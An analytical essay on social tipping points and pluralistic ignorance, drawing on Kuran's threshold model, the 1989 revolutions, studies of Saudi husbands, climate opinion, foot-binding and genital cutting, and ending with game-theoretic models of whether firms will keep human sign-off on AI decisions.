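Suppose ten doctors share a practice, and each must either defend sign-off for routine renewals or say openly that it should end. Reputation is worth 10 points multiplied by the share of the practice on one's side, and honesty is worth up to 10 points. Ben's private wish for change is 0.8. If *S* is the share of doctors who speak out, speaking out is worth 10*S* + 8 to him, and defending sign-off is worth 10(1 − *S*) + 2. These are equal when *S* is 0.2, so he will speak out once two of the ten have. With these numbers, each doctor's threshold is 1 minus their wish for change.

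| Doctor | Wish for change last year | Number who must speak out first | Wish for change this year | Number who must speak out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.7 | 3 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Carla | 0.7 | 3 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Dev | 0.6 | 4 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Ella | 0.5 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Finn | 0.4 | 6 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Grace | 0.3 | 7 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Hugo | 0.2 | 8 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Ines | 0.1 | 9 | 0.2 | 8 |
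| Jon | 0.0 | 10 | 0.1 | 9 |

Last year, only Ann spoke out. The software has since improved, and everyone else's wish for change has risen by 0.1. Half the practice now privately favours ending sign-off, but Ann is still the only one saying so, because Ben and Carla are each waiting for a second person to speak out. Anyone listening to the doctors would conclude that nothing had changed.

Then Ben decides to retire, and his reputation matters a quarter less to him. With only Ann speaking out, both options are now worth 8.75 points to him, so his threshold falls from two to one. He joins her, Carla follows the two of them, Dev follows the three, and so on until Jon follows the other nine. The year's shift in opinion had raised the average wish for change from 0.45 to 0.54 with no visible effect, but Ben's decision to retire led all ten doctors to speak against sign-off without changing anyone's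 opinion of it.

Grace, Hugo, Ines and Jon still privately prefer sign-off, but now they are the ones hiding their views. Kuran uses this reversal to explain why revolutionary governments so often persecute people who marched for them. These governments saw how quickly the last government's support disappeared, and they suspect, often correctly, that some of their own supporters would desert too.

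A change in expectations could have had the same effect as Ben's retirement. If an anonymous survey this year had shown that five doctors wanted change, and everyone had expected those five to say so, Finn would have joined them and the rest would have followed. A similar survey last year would have found four in favour, which was too few to bring in a fifth. In the 1989 model, growing discontent can likewise make a collapse possible, but the collapse starts only when there is a change in what people expect of one another or in the rewards for taking sides.

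### The surprise of 1989

On 7 October 1989, East Germany's communist government celebrated its fortieth anniversary. Two days later, 70,000 people demonstrated in Leipzig, and the security forces let them march. On 4 November, half a million people gathered in East Berlin, according to the German journal APuZ (2019). The Berlin Wall fell five days later, and the communist governments of Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania lost their grip on power within weeks.

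Few people had expected this, including those who took part. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) reports a survey from a few months later that asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had completely surprised them. In 1989, a year before reunification, 23% of West Germans surveyed thought the two countries would definitely or probably reunite in the foreseeable future, up from 7% in 1983, according to figures published by GHDI, an online archive of German history.

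On Kuran's account, East Germans struggled to foresee the revolution because they hid their views from one another. Each knew her own grievances and those of a few friends, but not how many strangers shared them or how large a crowd each stranger would need to see before joining it. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had made criticism safer, and police restraint suggested that marching was less dangerous than people had thought. Each large march then made the next one look safer. Success in one country also encouraged people in the next. *The Logic of Revolutions* (Kuran and Romero, 2019) attributes this to changes in the payoffs people expect from taking part.

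Reform can therefore be riskier for an unpopular government than repression. Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century historian of the French Revolution, thought that "the most perilous moment for a bad government" came when it tried to improve. Kuran finds the same pattern in Iran, where the Shah gave the press more freedom shortly before his fall. A CIA study had called the Shah's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before he fled. In December 1978, aides to his opponent, Ayatollah Khomeini, were still looking for a country that would take Khomeini in when his French visa ran out the following April.

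A collapse looks inevitable in hindsight. People who had kept quiet can now talk about grievances that were real, and historians can build almost any explanation out of them. Others invent a past as secret dissidents because it is now useful to have one. Tocqueville wrote that the French Revolution took the world by surprise and yet was "the inevitable outcome of a long period of gestation". In Kuran's model, both the surprise and the sense of inevitability are understandable, but the inevitability is partly an illusion. If Ben hadn't retired, there would have been nothing to explain, and his colleagues' complaints would have stayed private.

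Using surveys from 1990, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp argues that East German protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the regime. This seems at odds with the idea that the population was in awe of its government's strength. But the protesters answered after they had won, when it was easy to remember having been confident. Early marchers may also have been unusually optimistic, while people who stayed home may have thought the government invincible.

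### From fraternities to campus drinking

Research on pluralistic ignorance began with American students, well before Kuran. The psychologist Floyd Allport wrote about the "illusion of universality of opinions" in 1924, and introduced the term "pluralistic ignorance" in a 1931 book with his student Daniel Katz. Katz had surveyed students at Syracuse University about admitting members of racial minorities to their fraternities. Most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection, but they consistently voted to keep minorities out. They wrongly believed that most other members objected.

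Psychologists have since asked why people who hide their own feelings don't suspect others of doing the same. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants were confused by a task but didn't ask for help because they feared embarrassment. When they saw that others didn't ask either, they assumed those people had understood. People feel their own fear but can't see anyone else's. They also tend to overestimate how much their feelings show on their faces, so each thinks she looks more confused than the others do.

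Prentice and Miller applied the idea to drinking at Princeton University in 1993. They asked undergraduates to rate their own comfort with students' drinking habits, and the average student's, on an 11-point scale. Students put their own comfort at about 5.3 and the average student's at about 7. They could easily see heavy drinking on campus but not other students' unease about it, so they could reasonably have assumed that the people at a party were enthusiastic about drinking.

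The researchers also followed students over a term. Men's private attitudes moved towards what they believed the norm to be, so the mistaken belief was starting to come true. Women's attitudes did not shift in a comparable way. Students who thought their views differed from other students' also tended to feel more alienated from campus life, even though the difference was largely imaginary.

The men's response suggests that pluralistic ignorance can end without anyone revealing the truth, because people may adopt the view they wrongly attribute to others. Doctors who wrongly believed that their colleagues saw no point in reading renewals might gradually come to see no point in it themselves, and a survey would then find no hidden support for reading them.

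### What Saudi husbands thought

The clearest evidence that correcting a mistake can change behaviour comes from Saudi Arabia, where custom gave husbands a large say in whether their wives worked. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men in Riyadh, aged 18 to 35, and met them in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city. Each man said anonymously whether he thought women should be free to work outside the home. He then guessed how many others in the room had said yes, with a reward for the most accurate guess.

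The researchers also ran a separate national survey of about 1,500 married men of the same ages. In that survey, 82% supported women working outside the home, and 92% underestimated how many other men did.

The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men in Riyadh the true figure for their group. Every man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. About 32% of the men who had learned the truth chose the service, compared with 23% of the rest. When the researchers called back three to five months later, about 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group. About 6% had interviewed for one, compared with 1%. The difference in how many wives were working outside the home was small enough to be due to chance.

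The effect was therefore large at the first steps and uncertain at the last, which also depended on employers. In another experiment, the team told women how many men supported women working. These women were more likely to choose a temporary job outside the home and to turn up for it.

It probably helped that a man's mistake about his neighbours' views was a real obstacle, because he worried what they would think of a husband whose wife worked. It probably also helped that once he learned the truth, he could act on it by ticking a box in private.

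### Climate change and the limits of correction

Misjudgements about climate change are just as widespread, but correcting them has achieved much less. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in 125 countries and found that 69% said they would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming, while people guessed, on average, that 43% of their compatriots would. In the United States, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found that 66% to 80% of 6,119 people supported various major climate policies, but the average guess was 37% to 43%. Even supporters of these policies tended to think they were in a minority.

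*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger et al., 2025) tested what happens when people learn how many others hold pro-climate views. The 3,653 participants, from 11 countries, underestimated that number by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Learning the true level had little effect on most of the outcomes measured. The estimated increase in people's willingness to express their own pro-climate opinion was very small, at 0.05 on a standardised scale, and its 90% interval ran from −0.02 to 0.11, so there may have been no increase.

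Miller gives several reasons why correcting people's beliefs about what others think often has less effect than hoped. People may not believe the figures, since that would mean admitting that their own observations misled them. Those who do change their estimates usually move only part of the way towards the true figure. And a person can learn that most people agree with her and still fear the few who don't. White American parents in the 1950s who discovered that most other white parents would let their children play with Black children might still have worried about one disapproving neighbour.

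Correcting these misjudgements also changes some kinds of behaviour more than others. In Chernoff and Davison's study of American students, correcting mistaken beliefs about their peers' sexual behaviour led women to report fewer partners over the next six months and men to report using condoms more often. It had no effect on how often either group talked to their partners about safe sex. People can do some things quietly once they stop feeling unusual, but talking about safe sex can still be awkward even when everyone approves of it.

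Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about others' views has worked better when they learned the truth together or when the mistake was the main thing stopping them from acting differently. Schroeder and Prentice reduced student drinking by holding discussions in which students heard their peers' real views. In Australia, taxpayers claimed fewer deductions after learning that others valued honesty more than they had thought, according to their tax records.

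A survey showing that many doctors are impatient with sign-off would probably do more to encourage them to sign without reading in private than to get anyone to propose abolishing sign-off at a meeting. Doctors who proposed it openly would risk the disapproval of the licensing board, much as other people risk the disapproval of their neighbours.

### Why beliefs about others lag behind

Most explanations of pluralistic ignorance involve people hiding their views or seeing an unrepresentative sample of other people. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) shows mathematically that it can arise without either, because people's attitudes change faster than their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

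In their model, everyone has an attitude *y* between −1, for an old norm, and 1, for a new one. Everyone also has a belief *ỹ* about the average attitude of the group. People can act in support of either norm or stay silent, and they choose by weighing material benefits, the cost of speaking up, their own attitude and what they think others approve of. After each round, the belief about others changes by

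*α*(*y* − *ỹ*) + *β*(*x̄* − *ỹ*) + *γb*.

The first term pulls it towards the person's own attitude, because people tend to assume that others are like them. The second pulls it towards the average behaviour she can see, *x̄*. The third reflects the benefit *b* of the new norm. Her own attitude changes by a similar rule, except that the first term pulls it towards what she has just done.

Suppose a doctor now mildly favours ending sign-off (*y* = 0.2), but still believes her colleagues strongly support sign-off (*ỹ* = −0.8) and sees them all following it (*x̄* = −1). If *α* and *β* are both 0.1 and the benefit term is negligible, her own change of mind raises her belief about her colleagues by 0.10 and what she sees lowers it by 0.02, so it ends the round at −0.72. Her colleagues may have changed their minds as much as she has, but none of them has acted on it yet, so nobody has much reason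 to notice.

The researchers compare "tight" cultures, which have strict norms and punish people who break them, with "loose" ones, which are more tolerant. In their simulations, misjudgement in loose cultures rises quickly to a high peak and then fades, because people readily change their minds and behaviour. In tight cultures it peaks lower and later, and lasts longer. In both, misjudgement eventually disappears if everyone can see everyone else, but it can persist if people see only their neighbours.

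Tight cultures take much longer to adopt a beneficial new norm, but more of their members adopt it in the end because the pressure to conform eventually favours it. In loose cultures, people who sincerely believe in the old norm can hold out indefinitely. To speed up change, Gavrilets and colleagues therefore recommend publicising the new norm's benefits and accurate opinion polls in loose cultures, and making dissent safer in tight ones, for example through anonymity or legal protection.

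A licensed profession such as medicine probably resembles a tight culture more than a loose one. If so, doctors might misjudge one another's views moderately at any given time but keep doing so for years. A safe way to speak out would then matter more to them than another study of the software's accuracy.

These results come from a model that the researchers didn't fit to data. Part of the lag in loose cultures comes from their assumption that people's own attitudes there respond more strongly to benefits than their beliefs about others do. In data from 55 nations, Geiger and colleagues did find slightly more misjudgement in looser countries, and Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that the surveys took place when misjudgement there was near its peak. But in the model, misjudgement rises and then falls in every culture, so the opposite finding could also have fit if the surveys had taken place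 at a different time. Testing the model would require following the same countries for years.

### Are the gaps real?

All the evidence of pluralistic ignorance compares what people say they think with what others guess they think, and either can be wrong. People may tell a researcher what sounds respectable. If some of the 69% who said they would give 1% of their income would not do so, those who guessed 43% may have understood their fellow citizens better than the comparison suggests. Princeton students might likewise have understated their own comfort with drinking to seem sensible.

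Researchers can check for this with a list experiment. They show one group a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus the sensitive statement, and ask only how many statements each person agrees with. A person's total doesn't reveal their view of the sensitive statement, but the difference between the groups' averages gives the share who agree with it. When Bursztyn and colleagues did this with Saudi men, they found almost the same level of support for women's work as when they asked directly. That makes the Saudi gap hard to dismiss as politeness, but it doesn't show that people answered sincerely in surveys without such a check.

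People who have little idea how common a view is often guess near 50%, which is too low if the true figure is 80% and too high if it is 20%. Gavrilets and colleagues cite a similar pattern in data on affirmative action. People underestimate support for it in countries where a majority approves, and overestimate it where a minority does. The researchers read this as evidence of countries near a tipping point, but uncertainty alone would produce the same pattern.

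People who are unsure tend to guess near 50%, but this can't explain every case. Americans' average guess about support for climate policy was below 50%, when actual support was well above it. Paying people for accurate guesses, as in Riyadh, also discourages them from picking the middle. Still, a ten-point gap in a survey without such safeguards is weak evidence that people in a group misjudge each other's views, and even weaker evidence that correcting them would change anything.

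### Explaining a collapse and predicting one

Kuran accepts that his theory can't be used to predict when a government will fall. He argues that revolutions should
keep surprising people as long as they hide their preferences. In a 1995 article, he wrote that anyone could refute him by producing a theory that accurately forecast revolutions, including their timing.

That test is real but lenient. Every surprising revolution counts in the theory's favour, but a quiet country doesn't count against it, because people there might be hiding their discontent or the right trigger might not have come. His own 1989 article illustrates the difficulty. It cited Albania and North Korea as badly run dictatorships of a kind that tends to survive as long as the ruling elite stays united. Albania's communists had lost power by 1992, while North Korea's government is still in place.

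*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019) used computer simulations to test whether Kuran's model explains why such cascades are possible but rare. Their rarity makes forecasting harder still, because someone who always predicts that nothing will happen will nearly always be right. Miller observes that researchers have also seldom predicted where pluralistic ignorance would occur, and have mostly stumbled on cases of it. The timescale in the model by Gavrilets and colleagues is uncertain too, since 500 rounds might represent 50 to 100 days for a habit like recycling, or 10 to 40 years for attitudes to abortion.

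Better knowledge of private opinion would help, but it might not be enough. Several of Eastern Europe's communist parties ran confidential opinion surveys, and Czechoslovakia's bulletin of results carried the warning "not even for your friends and acquaintances". By the late 1980s, secret surveys in the region showed a steep fall in faith in communism, but the leaders who could read them were still unprepared for 1989. Some thought reform would win people back, and others didn't realise how quickly private discontent could turn into open opposition. A hospital that surveyed its doctors anonymously would have much the same problem. It would learn how many of them wanted to stop reading renewals, but not how many colleagues each doctor would need to see stop before doing the same.

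## Have real norms been overturned in this way?

Foot-binding in China is the best-known case of a norm that seems to have tipped. For centuries, mothers bent their young daughters' toes under the foot and bandaged them tightly to produce a pointed foot about four inches long. The process was extremely painful and left women largely housebound. China's Manchu rulers tried and failed to ban the practice in 1665 and 1847. Yet in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919.

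In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie argues that foot-binding was a convention that trapped even families who disliked it. Parents bound a girl's feet so that she could marry well. If every other family wanted brides with bound feet, a family that stopped alone would ruin its daughter's prospects. If all families stopped together, no daughter's prospects would suffer.

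Mackie's model has a tipping point, beyond which any family does better by stopping foot-binding. It also has a lower threshold, at which families who stop together are better off than when everyone bound, because their children can marry one another. Missionaries founded the first society against foot-binding in 1874. Its members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. A Chinese society that set up its headquarters in Shanghai in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Centola's confederates only had to keep typing "Mary", but these families had to find spouses for their children, and the pledge gave them other families to marry into.

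The reformers also told people about the harm and pointed out that the rest of the world managed without foot-binding. In the model, this lowers the tipping point, until the families who have already pledged are enough to tip everyone else. A campaign could therefore spend years changing many people's minds before their behavior visibly changed.

### Pledges or factories?

The anthropologist Hill Gates doubts that the reformers did much to end foot-binding. The people she surveyed almost never remembered hearing propaganda against it. The practice had been more common where girls could do useful work with bound feet, such as making textiles at home, and she argues that it declined as cheap factory goods replaced that work. On her account, incentives changed and no committed minority was needed. Mackie replies that the reformers may have influenced the countryside indirectly, and that the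 two explanations are compatible.

He is less willing to credit modernisation in general, because it was too slow. In one survey, parents arranged 54% of the urban marriages that took place between 1900 and 1938, and still arranged 31% in the late 1940s, whereas foot-binding in the cities mostly ended between 1895 and 1912. But Granovetter's model shows that a slow cause can have a sudden effect, so the speed of foot-binding's collapse doesn't rule out a gradual change in incentives.

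The Tinghsien figures also don't show how sudden the collapse was. A fall from 94% to zero over 20 years could have been a three-year cascade or a steady decline of almost five points a year.

### Forty-five communities in Sudan

Mackie thought the same trap sustained female genital cutting, including infibulation, its most severe form, in which the wound is sewn almost shut. In a 1980 survey of Somali university students, 60% of the women wanted to abolish cutting, but 66% planned to have it done to their daughters. If Mackie was right, campaigners could end the practice by persuading enough families to stop at the same time. Development agencies have spent millions of dollars a year on programmes based on this idea.

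Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, tested it. In their simplest model, a marriage is worth *b* to a family, cutting costs the family *c*, and marriages succeed only between families with the same practice. If a share *p* of families cut, a family that cuts can expect *pb* − *c*, and one that doesn't can expect (1 − *p*)*b*. These are equal when

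*p* = (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*).

If *b* is 10 and *c* is 2, the threshold is 60%. Every family does better by cutting when more than 60% of families cut, and by not cutting when fewer do. No mixture can last, so each community should end up with a cutting rate close to zero or 100%.

The researchers estimated cutting rates in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira in 2013, using data on about 2,300 girls starting primary school. Parents may not tell officials the truth about cutting, so the team looked for henna. Families there put henna on a young girl's feet only when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the girls' feet, and doctors asked the girls about the henna during a routine medical examination.

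One community had a cutting rate of 100%. The other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap separating communities that cut from communities that didn't. Efferson and colleagues also tested how strongly 2,260 adults associated drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. If two opposing norms had coexisted, the scores should have formed two clusters, but they formed one. The researchers concluded that a simple story of families collectively trapped in cutting "cannot be correct".

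### What survives of the convention account

UC San Diego's *It takes a village or 10* explains that Mackie has always stressed the need for villages that intermarry to stop cutting together. But this doesn't solve the simple model's problem, because a marriage market covering several villages should move all of them to the same extreme. Efferson and colleagues also modelled villages with two separate marriage markets, and a mixture of cutting and non-cutting families still couldn't last.

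A better defence of Mackie is that a mixture could take years to disappear, even if it is unstable as the model implies. If Gezira was partway through abandoning cutting in 2013, data from a single summer would show mixed communities even if the model was right.

Families may also be coordinating on something other than marriage. Shell-Duncan, Wander and colleagues (2011) concluded from interviews and a survey of women in Senegal and the Gambia that cutting mattered mainly as a way for younger women to win acceptance from older women who had been cut. Mackie had already broadened the theory. In *Social Dynamics of Abandonment of Harmful Practices* (2009), he and John LeJeune describe cutting as a social norm maintained by a range of rewards and punishments. This broader theory is more realistic but harder to test, because it no longer predicts exactly which people have to stop together.

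The simple model's least plausible assumption is that all families are alike. A researcher interviewed in Colby College's *Beyond the Tipping Point* found that almost every household has its own threshold for giving up cutting. In Granovetter's model, if thresholds vary widely enough, there is no tipping point, and the community settles at a stable mixture of families that cut and families that don't, even though every family is responding to its neighbours. So the Sudanese results are strong evidence against an all-or-nothing trap but much weaker evidence against social influence.

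Some declines in cutting may have little to do with either. The economist Yuya Kudo compared Burkina Faso, whose government campaigned against cutting, with neighbouring Mali. People in Burkina Faso now dislike the practice much more than people in Mali do. This is true even of those born before the campaign, when the two countries had very similar rates of cutting. Kudo suspects that cutting declined in Burkina Faso because people's preferences changed.

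People can also leave a norm in stages. La Ferrara (2025) models a "stepping stone", an intermediate practice that makes a change possible when the social penalty for switching directly would be too high, and applies the idea to changes in the type of female genital cutting in Somalia. Suppose that moving from the old practice to the intermediate one is worth 3, and moving from there to the new one is worth another 3. If the direct switch carries a social penalty of 8, nobody makes it for a gain of 6. But if each smaller step carries a penalty of only 2, everyone gains by taking both. Utah's phased plan for prescription renewals also moves in steps, and human sign-off could disappear that way, with no single moment at which doctors abandoned it.

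### Whom to persuade first

Suppose that ten families would stop cutting once 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9 others had stopped, respectively, and that a campaign can permanently persuade any two of them to stop regardless. The campaign succeeds if it persuades the two most reluctant families, because the two most willing then follow, which makes four, and the rest soon join. It fails if it makes the more obvious choice and persuades the two most willing, because the next family is waiting for three others to stop.

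*The promise and the peril of using social influence* (Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, 2020) shows that this holds generally when everybody the campaign approaches is persuaded. A campaign that starts with willing people wins over those who would have followed anyway, leaving fewer to follow later. But a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities confirmed that reluctant people are harder to persuade. People also tend to mix with others who think like them, so a change that begins among one sort of person may never reach the rest. When the simulations included such differences, a random sample was the most reliable target. Programmes against female genital cutting have traditionally worked with communities that already favoured stopping.

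The choice of target often made little difference, however. People's feelings before the campaign mattered most. If most were reluctant, hardly anyone followed those the campaign had persuaded, even when it reached half the population. Centola's players had no such reluctance.

Pressure can also make a practice more popular. In 1956, a council of local men in the Meru district of Kenya banned female genital cutting. Many people saw the council members as puppets of the British colonial authorities. Thousands of people defied the ban over the next three years, and some girls cut each other with razor blades. Defying the ban had become partly a way of asserting their identity.

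Efferson, Vogt and Fehr simulated two groups whose members usually copied their own group but sometimes reacted against the other. The more often people reacted against the other group, the less a change usually spread, and the groups could settle permanently on opposite practices. The number of people a campaign had persuaded was then a poor guide to how many more would follow.

### The wrong label

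*Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of identity in an experiment around the 2020 American elections. Participants earned money by making the same choice as others, and each group settled on one of the options. The researchers then changed the payoffs for a random half of each group, giving them a strong reason to choose the other option.

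With neutral labels, groups moved quickly to the new option. In other groups, the researchers labelled the options with partisan political images, which did not affect anyone's payoff. These groups had reached their first agreement faster, but after the payoffs changed they kept disagreeing, which cost everyone money.

Half the group is twice the minority that was enough in Centola's experiment, and these people had money at stake, yet a picture stopped the change. The experiment took place during an election season, when partisan feeling was unusually strong, and an image on a screen is different from a profession's identity. Still, the result suggests that measuring critical mass with neutral options could greatly underestimate the number of people needed if delegating decisions to AI became associated with one political party or with Silicon Valley.

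### Spelling by decree

Language offers far more examples of completed change than marriage customs do. *The dynamics of norm change in the cultural evolution of language* (Amato, Lacasa and colleagues, 2018) tracks 2,541 changes in English and Spanish spelling and vocabulary through a large collection of books published between 1800 and 2008. It identifies three distinct patterns, depending on whether a formal institution imposed the change, an informal authority encouraged it, or it happened spontaneously.

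When the Royal Spanish Academy, a formal institution of this kind, changes a spelling rule, printers and teachers can all switch at about the same time. Dictionaries have a looser influence. When no authority intervenes, a new form has to spread from writer to writer. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Study identifies how social norms change*, Lucas Lacasa compared regulated change to a material responding to an external magnetic field. Each particle lines up with the field, whether or not its neighbours do.

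An abrupt change is therefore weak evidence of tipping if an authority acted at the time, and much better evidence if none did.

### Same-sex marriage

The reversal of opinion on same-sex marriage in the United States can look gradual or sudden depending on what one measures. In 1996, the polling company Gallup found that 27% of Americans thought the law should recognise such marriages. That rose to 42% in 2006 and 61% in 2016, a gain of 15 points in one decade and 19 in the next. Support passed half in about 2011 with no obvious acceleration, reached 71% in 2022 and then levelled off. This was fast for a change in moral opinion, but the national figures show no threshold.

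The law changed very differently. Massachusetts became the first state to allow same-sex marriage in 2004, and eight more had followed by the end of 2012. By June 2015 the total was 37, and the Supreme Court then extended the right to every state. Most of the late surge came from federal judges, after the Supreme Court in 2013 struck down part of a federal law against recognising these marriages. The judges cited one another's rulings, so there was some feedback among them, but the public didn't suddenly change its mind, even though a graph of the state totals looks like a textbook cascade.

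The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied how Americans responded to the 2015 ruling. People came to think that others were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes didn't change. A court can evidently shift normative expectations quickly even when private opinion changes no faster than usual.

A national average could rise steadily even if opinion within smaller groups changed suddenly. This would happen if one family, church or workplace after another switched views over 20 years. Testing for this would require repeated surveys of people who know each other, but national polls are of strangers.

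### Missing failures and misleading curves

Historians have plenty of material on movements that succeeded, such as membership figures from the societies against foot-binding and many books on the revolutions of 1989. A few families who tried to abandon a custom, attracted no followers and gave up would probably have left no record. Estimates of the critical mass based on famous successes will therefore be too low. The estimate of 0.3% from English and Spanish usage has this problem, because the words that disappeared were once rare too, just like the words that took over. To learn how often a minority of a given size succeeds, researchers would also need to count the failures.

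An S-shaped curve is also not proof that people influenced each other. Suppose doctors pay no attention to each other, and each stops reading renewals when the software's error rate falls below what she will tolerate. If the error rate falls steadily and doctors' tolerances follow a bell curve, the share who have stopped will still follow an S-shaped curve. It might be 2% in year 6, 16% in year 8, 50% in year 10, 84% in year 12 and 98% in year 14.

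Reversing the cause would help to tell the difference. If the software got worse again, these independent doctors would go back to reading, whereas doctors caught in a cascade mostly would not. Such reversals seldom happen, and several possible causes usually change together. Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) divides the reasons for following a custom into its intrinsic value to people, its material payoff and its social consequences. In China around 1900, all three were changing, as reformers attacked the custom's intrinsic value, factories changed its material payoff and pledges changed its social consequences.

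Self-reports can also be inaccurate. Cloward's *False commitments* found that people in Kenya hid their real views on cutting and early marriage, partly in the hope of material benefits. A survey could therefore record that a practice had ended when it had only continued in secret. The henna photographs avoided this problem, but few norms leave such visible evidence.

### Warnings in advance

In theory, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. In the hospital group where doctors' thresholds average 25%, a bad week might lead a few extra doctors to stop reading. If the spread of thresholds is 10 points, only about 1% of that increase remains three rounds later. If the spread is 12, close to the critical value of 12.2, more than a third remains. The hospital might notice that lapses were lasting longer even though few doctors had stopped for good.

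The ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake and detected such warning signs more than a year before its food web finished changing. Researchers have done little comparable testing on social norms, for which frequent, reliable measurements are rare.

Slow recovery would also warn of only some collapses. It can appear when incentives gradually bring a group closer to its tipping point. But a committed minority that arrived all at once, or a survey that suddenly revealed what everyone thought, could push a group past that point while it was still recovering quickly from small disturbances.

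## Is human authority over AI a convention or a costly restraint?

Most tipping models describe norms that people do better by leaving once enough others have left. Foot-binding in China was such a norm, because a family that stopped alone risked its daughters' marriage prospects. A firm that stops having people approve its software's decisions, by contrast, may save money even if its competitors keep the practice.

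The human-authority norm might instead be a costly restraint, meaning that each firm gives up an advantage it would be tempted to take regardless of what other firms did. In that case, no firm needs others to delegate authority to AI before it does so itself, and there is no critical mass to measure. Only something that changes the payoffs, such as a law or customer anger, can keep firms from delegating.

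### Two insurers, two games

Suppose two insurers, Firm A and Firm B, use software to decide claims, and each can keep human sign-off or delegate. In each cell below, the first number is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's. The first table shows a coordination game.

| | Firm B keeps sign-off | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps sign-off | 5, 5 | 0, −2 |
| Firm A delegates | −2, 0 | 3, 3 |

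In this case, hospitals distrust an insurer's unsigned decisions as long as the other insurer still signs its own. If B keeps sign-off, A gets 5 by keeping it too and −2 by delegating. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating too and 0 by keeping sign-off, because it pays for reviewers while B undercuts it. Both keeping sign-off and both delegating are therefore stable, since neither firm would gain by changing alone.

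The other table is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Firm B keeps sign-off | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps sign-off | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| Firm A delegates | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now suppose nobody minds a missing signature. A firm gains 3 units by delegating, whatever its rival does, and the rival loses 5 because customers switch. Both firms delegate and end up with 3 each, although they would have had 5 each if neither had delegated.

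*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies the same two games to people who work with AI. Checking AI output carefully is a prisoner's dilemma, because each person can save time by passing the work on unchecked. Agreeing within a small team to disclose AI use is a coordination game. Hila adds that real situations mix the two.

An older example shows how hard the two can be to tell apart. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) quotes a Newsweek report on why professional hockey players didn't wear helmets even after one of them suffered a terrible head injury. Many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, which is a reason to leave it off even if everyone else wears one. Others feared ridicule, which would fade once helmets were normal. Both groups went bareheaded, so spectators couldn't tell which reason a player had.

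Schelling distinguishes situations by what it takes to sustain the better outcome. In some, that outcome is self-enforcing once people confidently expect it. In a prisoner's dilemma, it requires coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way to make each person's choice conditional on everyone else's.

### What a penalty changes

The two tables differ only in what a firm gets by delegating alone, which is −2 in the first and 8 in the second. So a penalty of 10 on a firm that delegates alone turns the prisoner's dilemma into the coordination game. The penalty might come from hospitals refusing the firm's paperwork or customers leaving. A penalty of 2 would not be enough, because the firm would still get 6 by delegating and only 5 by keeping sign-off.

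The penalty has to disappear when both firms delegate, because nobody then expects a signature. This is Bicchieri's point that social norms "transform mixed-motive games into coordination ones" only while each person expects enough others to comply. On this view, sign-off can be a restraint that would be costly without the norm and still tip like a convention.

Nyborg (2019), in *No Man is an Island*, models this kind of social pressure. People who contribute to a shared good approve of one another, so contributors receive more approval as more people contribute. If this reward is large enough, there is a tipping point. Nyborg describes a similar mechanism in her work on smoking in Norway, where norms appear to have changed after a major change to the law in 1988. Non-smokers who seldom encounter smoke indoors object strongly to it, while those who are used to it hardly react. Patients might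 likewise object to unsigned prescriptions only while these are rare.

A regulator's fine works differently if it stays the same however many firms delegate. With a certain fine of 10, a firm that delegates gets −2 if its rival keeps sign-off and −7 if its rival also delegates. Keeping sign-off pays 5 and 0 in those cases, so it is always better. The norm then has no tipping point and holds as long as inspections continue.

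The two insurers could also keep each other from delegating. Suppose each keeps sign-off until the other delegates, and then delegates for good. A firm that breaks this truce gains 3 units this year and loses 2 in every later year. If each year has a 60% chance of being followed by another, the expected loss is also 3. If the chance is higher, a firm does better by keeping the truce. But each firm has to be able to see whether the other has delegated. With a hundred firms, retaliating against one cheat would also hurt the 98 that had kept sign-off.

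In *Social norms as solutions*, Nyborg, Anderies and colleagues (2016) ask whether policy can create tipping points where none exist. These examples suggest that it can, by letting people see and punish breaches of a norm. If employers had to tell rejected applicants whether a person had read their applications, applicants could start to avoid the firms where nobody had.

### When the gain from delegating grows

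Now suppose there are many identical firms. Delegation gains a firm *g*, and costs it 10 times the share of firms that still keep the norm. If 90% keep it, the cost is 9. A firm therefore delegates once *g* is greater than 10 times that share, which means that the norm tips when the share of firms delegating passes

1 − *g*/10.

| Gain from delegating (*g*) | Share that must delegate before the rest follow |
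|---|---|
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 8 | 20% |
| 9.5 | 5% |
| Above 10 | None |

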